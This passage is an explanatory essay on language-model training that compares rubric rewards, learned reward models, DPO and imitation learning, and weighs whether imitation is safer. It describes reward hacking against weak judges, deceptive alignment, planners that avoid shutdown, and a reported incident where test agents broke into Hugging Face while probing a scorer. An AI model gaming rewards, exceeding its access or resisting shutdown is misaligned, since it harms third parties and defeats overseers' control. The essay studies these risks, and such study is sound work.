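A rubric reward does not depend on how often people write a given answer, and two answers in quite different words can both earn full marks. But the best model-written rubrics drew on reference answers. These rubrics keep the content of a reference answer and drop its wording, so a mistake in the reference answer can become a requirement.

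Which answers earn credit depends heavily on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and checked its verdicts against those of three stronger models. In medicine, among the points for which an answer had just begun to earn credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent over training. Often the answer met only half of a two-part requirement. When a stronger judge was used in training, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

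Mahmoud and colleagues also found that likelihood can serve as a warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. With the weak judge, this gap stopped closing around when the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric omitted. Gupta and Joshi report that even after training with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model, while models that graded without it preferred the starting model, on 78.4 percent of prompts. Answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because most rubric points are met by including something. An answer could then gain by adding claims, and a false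 claim lowered the score only if a point happened to cover it.

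## What a separate ranking adds to likelihood

Training against a learned score takes two stages, first fitting a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then training the text model on the reward model's scores. In practice, this usually works better than fitting the text model directly to the comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this is puzzling, because direct fitting should work at least as well. A reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to, and it may lose some. The text model's own answers add none, because no person has judged them.

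### When both routes lead to the same model

Any text model p also defines a score, r(y) = log p(y). Fitting this score to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula gives the best-fitting text model directly. Call it p̂. The two-stage route instead finds the best-fitting score r and then maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) + H(p)

where H(p), the entropy of the model's answers, stands in for the usual penalty on moving away from a starting model. The optimum is p(y) = exp(r(y))/Z. Now suppose that reward models can express exactly the scores that text models define, no more and no fewer. The best-fitting score is then log p̂(y), and because exp(log p̂(y)) is p̂(y), the second stage simply returns p̂.

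If raters choose Canberra over Sydney in 73 percent of comparisons, the directly fitted model gives Canberra a probability of 0.73. The reward model gives the two answers scores of log 0.73 and log 0.27, and reinforcement learning turns these back into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of comparisons, however small or one-sided. They prove the same for DPO with its usual penalty, if the network can represent the optimum. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation.

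They also examine self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs demonstrations but no comparisons. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training treats the demonstrator's answer as the winner and the model's as the loser. In a linear version of the method, the update is

average of ∇log p over the demonstrator's texts − average of ∇log p over the model's own texts

The first average is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second is always zero, because Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y), and the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.4 and Sydney 0.6. Sampling Canberra pushes Canberra's score up by 0.6, and sampling Sydney pushes it down by 0.4, so the average push is 0.4 · 0.6 − 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.

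Linear SPIN is therefore SFT with extra sampling. The proof doesn't cover the version with DPO's logistic loss, which gives some pairs more weight than others. But it shows that a model learns nothing, on average, from its own text if every sample gets the same reward.

### Summaries from the same data

Swamy and colleagues tested where the equivalence fails by comparing the two routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. They fitted the text models and the reward models to the same human comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model, and used DPO as the optimiser throughout. The "offline" version trained the text model directly on the human comparisons. In the "online" version, the text model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the text model was then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones.

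With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the lead stayed about the same with only a fraction of the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements. It also improved the value of the objective that both versions are meant to optimise, so the gain did not come only from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

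Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found evidence against each.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own text is valuable in itself | The labels on that text come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons |
| Offline training fails to keep the model close to its starting point | Both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly tripling the training data with new prompts barely helped |
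| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | They were already better on familiar text |

They acknowledge that these factors may still contribute. The fourth test had a mixed result. With comparisons from a single model, online training that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO, so varied data may explain some of the gap.

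### Judging and producing

The preferred explanation is that judging is often simpler to learn than producing. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A few examples can be enough to learn the check, but learning the directions takes examples from all over the maze.

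On this account, the first stage finds a fairly simple reward model that fits the comparisons, and the second finds a text model that scores well under it. Together they search only among text models that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO searches among all text models and can end up with one that fits the comparisons for complicated reasons. The equivalence theorem does not describe practice because networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones equally well.

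If this is right, a small network should be able to judge summaries about as well as a large one. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the text model picked summaries nearly as good as those picked by a reward model the same size as the text model, and that a larger reward model did no better.

They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging an output is no easier than producing it. To test this, they asked for two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write. Online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. They also scored full-length summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a hidden human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To judge by this standard, a network would need access to the hidden summary, and it could then produce that summary just as easily.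 Online training did not improve the scores, although another pass of offline DPO improved them slightly.

Both results were as predicted, but they also have simpler explanations. When summaries are only two words long, no method can improve much on another. For ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict overlap with a text it wasn't given, and training against a poor reward model shouldn't help, whichever theory is right.

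With DPO, the text model's own probabilities serve as the reward model, through the score β log [p(y)/p₀(y)], where p₀(y) is the answer's probability before training. This kind of reward model usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that it can learn to rank answers without learning to produce good ones. This challenges part of the explanation for its lower accuracy, that it has to learn both. With β = 0.5, a right answer can gain a lead of 1 point if its probability rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, but an answer that started at one in a billion would still practically never appear.

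They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of points that visit each point exactly once. Such cycles are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A text model with a billion weights learned to tell valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3 percent accuracy on new examples, but it couldn't produce a single valid cycle. A separate reward model was 98.0 percent accurate at telling them apart.

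Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording instead. A separate reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of it, which is similar for answers with similar meanings, while a text model's score depends on the particular tokens. In one experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. On paraphrases of those statements, the separate reward model was always right, and the text model's score was right only about 2 percent of the time. Learning to favour certain words had lowered the text model's score for other words with the same meaning. When the subject changed rather than the wording, the text model's score was at least as accurate as the separate reward model's.

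In the Hamiltonian experiment, a network learned to judge answers without learning to produce them. This rules out the idea that a text model must learn to produce answers before it can judge them, but it doesn't show that judging and producing are equally hard. Sensitivity to wording could also explain why Swamy and colleagues' separate reward models ranked familiar summaries better. Either way, a separate reward model learns more from the same comparisons, which is enough to resolve the puzzle about information.

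### How much of the gain is a cure for drift

Some alignment researchers suspect that reinforcement learning helps mainly by reducing drift, in which case the learned ranking matters less than it seems.

Drift can't fully explain the results of the summary experiments. Swamy and colleagues also used their reward models to pick the best of several finished summaries, with no further training of the text model. The separate reward models picked better summaries than DPO's implicit scores did, and this difference can only come from the ranking. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so errors had little chance to accumulate. In the ROUGE-L test, the model trained on its own full-length text but didn't improve.

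Swamy and colleagues also doubt that a language model can learn to recover from mistakes the way a driver can, because it can't delete what it has written. That doubt is reasonable for a short summary, but a model that reasons at length can notice an error and correct it, as R1-Zero did. On-policy distillation also beat behaviour cloning on school mathematics problems without ranking whole answers. Drift could therefore account for much more of the gain in long answers. Testing this would require training two models on their own long answers, one with corrections from a demonstrator and the other with rankings.

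### One attempt and many

When a program checks the answers, the question becomes whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 percent of its attempts and another in 2 percent. Training raises the first figure to 80 percent and lowers the second to 0. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 to 40 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

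Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but their starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, success in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training problems, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. The starting model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, so training seemed to select from solutions the starting model could already produce.

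A model that guesses often enough can reach a correct numerical answer by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore argues that success over many attempts is misleading for such problems, and proposes counting only problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems in one test. Of the 25 that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess would have to pass every unit test.

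Yang (2026) raises a more serious problem in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. He tested nine public models under the answer-length limits used in earlier studies, and only one narrowly met his statistical standard for a real crossover. After he corrected for the number of tests, none did. The limits distort the comparison because cut-off answers count as wrong and base models tend to write longer answers. The table shows one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems.

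| Limit in tokens | Base answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but not reliably |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

With the highest limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that even an improved pass@k doesn't prove that training preserved everything the base model could do, since gains on some problems can hide losses on others.

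Yang's results for individual problems show how this happens. The base model solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, one model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. On average, training improved performance on hard problems. The later losses came from the 2 to 3 percent of previously solvable problems on which the model now almost always gave the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the losses were concentrated on problems where correct answers were rare. It suggests that a model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it has sampled a right one.

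### New abilities from examples and from practice

Imitation did better on this measure. Yang trained a model with 1.5 billion weights in several ways and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. The SFT version was ahead of the base model throughout. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Examples can contain solutions that the base model would hardly ever write, whereas a reward can only reinforce what the model tries.

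*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning on a larger set. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's examples probably supplied much of what was new, although the paper's title mentions only reinforcement learning.

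Practice alone may still produce something new when a long solution consists of familiar steps. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts, so no test would find the ability. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 90 percent per step, the model solves the long problem 4 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for a similar mechanism, in which training on solvable sub-tasks builds chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Whether this is a new ability or a more reliable old one is largely a matter of definition.

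Facts don't combine in this way. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning made models much better at answering factual questions within 64 attempts, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. This suggests that the models had mostly become better at recalling facts they already stored.

For someone who needs one good answer, a rise from 10 to 80 percent is valuable whether or not the ability is new. The experiments above used fairly small open models. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model at every number of attempts.

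### Actions the imitator never tries

If reinforcement learning depends on what the starting model tries, the imitation phase can limit what the model learns later. In the earlier chess example, 5 percent of players find a winning sacrifice. If only 20 recorded games reach that position, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them includes the sacrifice. If none does, a program that copies the recorded frequencies exactly gives the sacrifice a probability of zero, so it never plays the move in practice games and can't learn that the move wins.

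*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can be an obstacle. In some tasks with too few demonstrations, the cloned model leaves out actions it needs to match the demonstrator at least half of the time. In those cases, it can't learn to act nearly optimally however long it practises. Yet without rewards, no other way of learning from the same demonstrations can guarantee much better initial performance. A model can therefore be as good as possible by the standard of imitation and still be a poor starting point for later training.

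The proposed remedy is to account for the uncertainty that remains after only a few examples. Suppose there are two possible moves, and all 20 recorded players chose the first. If every level of preference between the two moves was equally plausible beforehand, the second move should get a probability of 1/22, or 4.5 percent. After 2,000 such records, it should get only 0.05 percent. The model therefore tries new moves more often where it has seen few examples and copies the recorded players closely where it has seen many. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would also make it try new moves, but would harm its play in positions where it has seen many examples.

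Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real robots. It made later reinforcement learning considerably more effective without worsening the starting performance. They did not test it on language. A language model gives every token some probability, so it never rules out an action completely, although a probability of one in a billion has the same effect in practice. Wagenmaker and colleagues also cite research on language models in which a lower imitation loss sometimes went with worse results after further training, because the models had become overconfident.

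## Whether pure imitation is the safer choice

The lack of a ranking criterion can also be an advantage. Training a model to raise a score reinforces any output that scores well, including one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. In imitation training, the model generates no outputs of its own, so it can't discover one that earns an undeserved score.

### The argument for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI that imitates people would very probably not cause human extinction.

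1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

They contrast this with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

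Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a similar advantage in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A system that predicts what its user would do, and then does it, won't plan to take over the world unless the user would. It may do things the user wouldn't, but only by mistake. A system trained with reinforcement learning, by contrast, may earn reward in a harmful way that no demonstrator would have considered.

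The argument by Cohen and Hutter covers extinction and little else. People lie, steal and start wars, and a perfect imitator would do so about as often. The first premise is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it describes people with ordinary human powers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that only imitates human goals could still outdo people by running many copies of itself that exchange information quickly. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is plausible for extinction but would be much less so for seizing and keeping power.

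### Models that exploit their scores

The advantage matters only if models exploit scores. Developers report that they do, and DeepSeek limited its use of learned rewards in R1's training for that reason. In a 2026 interview with CBS News, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio said that current methods "almost systematically" lead to reward hacking, in which a system cheats and tries to hide it. He compared this to drivers who are rewarded for arriving sooner and work out where the highway's speed detectors are so that they can slow down only there.

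Finished models can also pursue a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The evaluation organisation METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The incident doesn't prove that training on rewards caused this behaviour. Proving that would require a comparison with a purely imitative model in the same test.

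In June 2025, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that nearly all cases known at the time of AI systems cheating or evading shutdown came from contrived experiments that almost invited misbehaviour. A break-in at a real company is harder to dismiss as the result of a contrived setup.

### Tasks the imitator cannot copy

*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* suggests that a faithful simulation of a person could run faster as technology improves and become a trustworthy researcher with superhuman abilities. This depends on the simulation being faithful, and Christiano's main objection is that it often can't be.

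His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds 95 percent of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5 percent. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, its best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time, because the person never stacks them slowly.

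The cross-entropy loss has the same problem. To keep the loss finite, suppose the robot can manage a fast stack in at most 1 percent of attempts.

| | Fast success | Slow success | Failure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 0% | 5% | |
| Robot that usually succeeds | 1% | 94% | 5% | 4.52 |
| Robot that nearly always fails | 1% | 0% | 99% | 4.38 |

Slow success never occurs in the examples, so any probability placed on it is wasted. The robot that fails therefore has a lower loss than the one that succeeds slowly, although any user would prefer the slow one.

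Something similar happens in text. A mathematician may work out an answer in their head and write down only the result, while a model may need to write out the steps to find the same answer. If the examples contain only answers, the closest the model can come to imitating them is a quick guess. This helps explain why the Qwen model of Kwiatkowski and colleagues did so much worse after fine-tuning on bare answers than after training with a reward that left it free to reason first.

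Christiano answers the simpler objection that the person may not be very good at the task. The model can imitate a person who works with the help of another AI system, so the demonstrations can improve along with the technology. This doesn't solve the problem with the blocks, which arises when the learner is worse than the demonstrator in some respect. For that case he returns to maximisation, for example by having raters score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater can give the robot a high score for succeeding slowly, even though nobody demonstrated that. But this brings back a ranking criterion and a score that the model can learn to exploit.

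The objection weakens the case that imitation is useful more than it weakens the argument about extinction. A robot that drops its blocks is useless, but it isn't trying to take over. In other jobs, such as surgery, a model's closest imitation of a skilled person could unintentionally do serious harm.

### Planners inside the imitator

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that a network trained to imitate people could learn to plan in an unsafe way. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible network that imitates them should learn something like a planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan for the next year, while the network learns a planner with no time limit. For such a planner, avoiding shutdown and gathering resources could be useful steps towards almost any goal.

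Krueger is quite unsure how serious this is. Small mistakes in copying the planner may be harmless, and developers may be able to restrict training to networks that can't plan in this way.

Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version of the argument, in which "do this as well as possible" is simpler for the network than "do this as a person would". They reply that the network has to fit all of its examples, most of which are plainly not the work of perfect planners. A network that imitates people in most situations and plans perfectly in a few would be more complicated than one that always imitates people. Even very careful human work looks nothing like a plan that begins with taking over the world, so the examples should be enough to distinguish imitation from perfect planning.

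This reply is convincing for situations like those in the examples but weaker for situations that no writer has faced. If the person and the planner without a time limit make the same choices in every example, imitating either one gives the same loss, so the model's response to a new opportunity depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, in which part of a network acquires a goal of its own, imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its goal once the model is in use. They give two reasons to doubt that this would happen in an imitator. First, such a part would need beliefs about its own training and about the world afterwards, which are of little use for predicting human text. Second, its only contribution during training would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the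 imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should replace that part or turn it to better use. They admit that the second reason is not conclusive because it depends on the network's design.

### Harmful characters and harmful examples

A predictor can also produce a villain's behavior. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen (2022), in which a model starts treating its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. Such stories often end with the AI destroying humanity, so the model continues toward that ending.

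Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone deliberately starts such a story. Even then, they argue, the model would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can write that the AI seized every power station without being able to supply a plan that would work.

Accurately predicting a story about world domination doesn't require the model to find a working plan, because no author has one. Yudkowsky's example of the web page with two primes is different. The model's task there is harder than the writer's because the writer knew the primes before writing down their product.

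The reply doesn't cover lesser crimes, which authors do know how to commit. A novelist can write a convincing letter from a swindler, and so can a model that accurately imitates novelists. If the model's output also controls an email account, the letter reaches a real victim.

Experiments have shown that imitation alone can spread bad behavior. Emergent misalignment and the spread of misalignment through distillation both came from imitating examples, without any rewards. A developer who avoids rewards therefore still has to worry about what the examples demonstrate.

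### Rewards combined with imitation

Preference training usually adds a KL penalty that keeps the model near an imitator, which seems to offer the benefits of both preference training and imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, doubt that this works for advanced systems, because a model can stay close to a predictor of a trusted person without staying close to what that person would do.

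Suppose an imitator gives a harmful trick a probability of 0.001, even though the person it imitates would never use it. The trick gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. With β = 0.1, the optimum from the section on human preferences multiplies the odds of the trick by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 96 percent. If the imitator had matched the person's probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero. Pretrained models give some probability to text outside their data, so errors like this may be common.

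Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. The method has a formal limit on how far the system can stray, but it takes too much computation to use without approximations.

### Estimating what is true

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, would avoid both imitation and rewards for results. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training on human text may teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for pleasing people makes this worse. Their four-part system would instead estimate how likely statements are to be true.

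1. A program rewrites the training text so that it separates claims from facts. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" becomes a record that a certain person posted this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and the like count as facts.
2. A network called the Predictor learns to give probabilities to statements. These include statements that the data never confirm, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which might explain why people made the claims they did.
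3. A second network, the Explainer, proposes possible explanations. The Predictor judges how likely each one is and can average its answer over them.
4. Separate code decides what to do with the answer. It withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

Suppose three atlases name Canberra as the capital and ten casual posts name Sydney. An imitator that ignores the source names Canberra 23 percent of the time. Now suppose that other evidence suggests atlases are right 95 percent of the time and posts 60 percent. If the two cities were equally plausible beforehand and the sources made their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of Canberra are

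(0.95/0.05)³ / (0.60/0.40)¹⁰ = 6,859/58 ≈ 119

which is a probability of 99 percent. The system can therefore favour the less common answer without anyone ranking the two answers.

It still has to judge correctly which sources are independent. If the atlases had all copied from one another and counted as a single source, the same calculation would give Canberra only 25 percent. Bengio and colleagues expect true statements to prevail because one fact can explain many claims in different places. But a popular misconception can also explain many claims, and Krestnikov's networks failed to filter out errors that followed a consistent rule. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption that needs testing.

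The Predictor would provide a criterion for ranking claims that are true or false, but not for ranking essays or jokes. For instance, the remark that red is the best colour becomes a record that somebody said so. The system might estimate how many readers would prefer one essay to another, but someone would still have to decide whether readers' preference is the right standard.

Training the Predictor, like ordinary pretraining, uses a fixed collection of data, and nothing that happens after a prediction is released can reward the current network. Later observations can only be added to a new collection for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Consequence-invariance keeps what protects imitation from score exploitation, while separating claims from facts is meant to remove the pressure to behave like the people in the text.

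### How strong the safety case is

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a chosen harm beyond a set limit, even with the code that withholds answers. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with a similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share at any level of loss. If one in a million such networks were dangerous and training multiplied the share by at most 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. The proof is short. The difficult question is whether R and C are small, since neither can be computed directly in practice.

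The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The example given is a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, it would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example still makes coordination look rarer than it may be. A single blind spot in a network could produce thousands of similar errors, much as one "toxic persona" feature was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned. GPT-4o had learned to imitate people, which the Predictor is meant to avoid, so the finding doesn't refute the argument. But it suggests that coordinated errors can have a simple cause, and if so, R could be much larger than the multiplication implies.

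*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a release from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025, presents the result as showing that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. It also states that the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. Deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger systems that use the predictor to take actions all need separate arguments.

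### What exists so far

Most of Scientist AI remains a proposal. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that separates claims from facts but gives no completed algorithm, and it leaves testing to future work. MATS, a research training programme, describes a project to test whether this separation helps when some sources are unreliable.

The Predictor's direct answer to a question is supposed to agree with the answer it reaches by averaging over possible explanations. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models already have this property. Earlier research gives some reason for doubt, since language models have violated even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

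In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which it called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had shifted towards goals it could reach sooner, because dangerous systems seemed to be arriving earlier than he had expected. It now aims to show that a different way of training AI need not lead to reward hacking.
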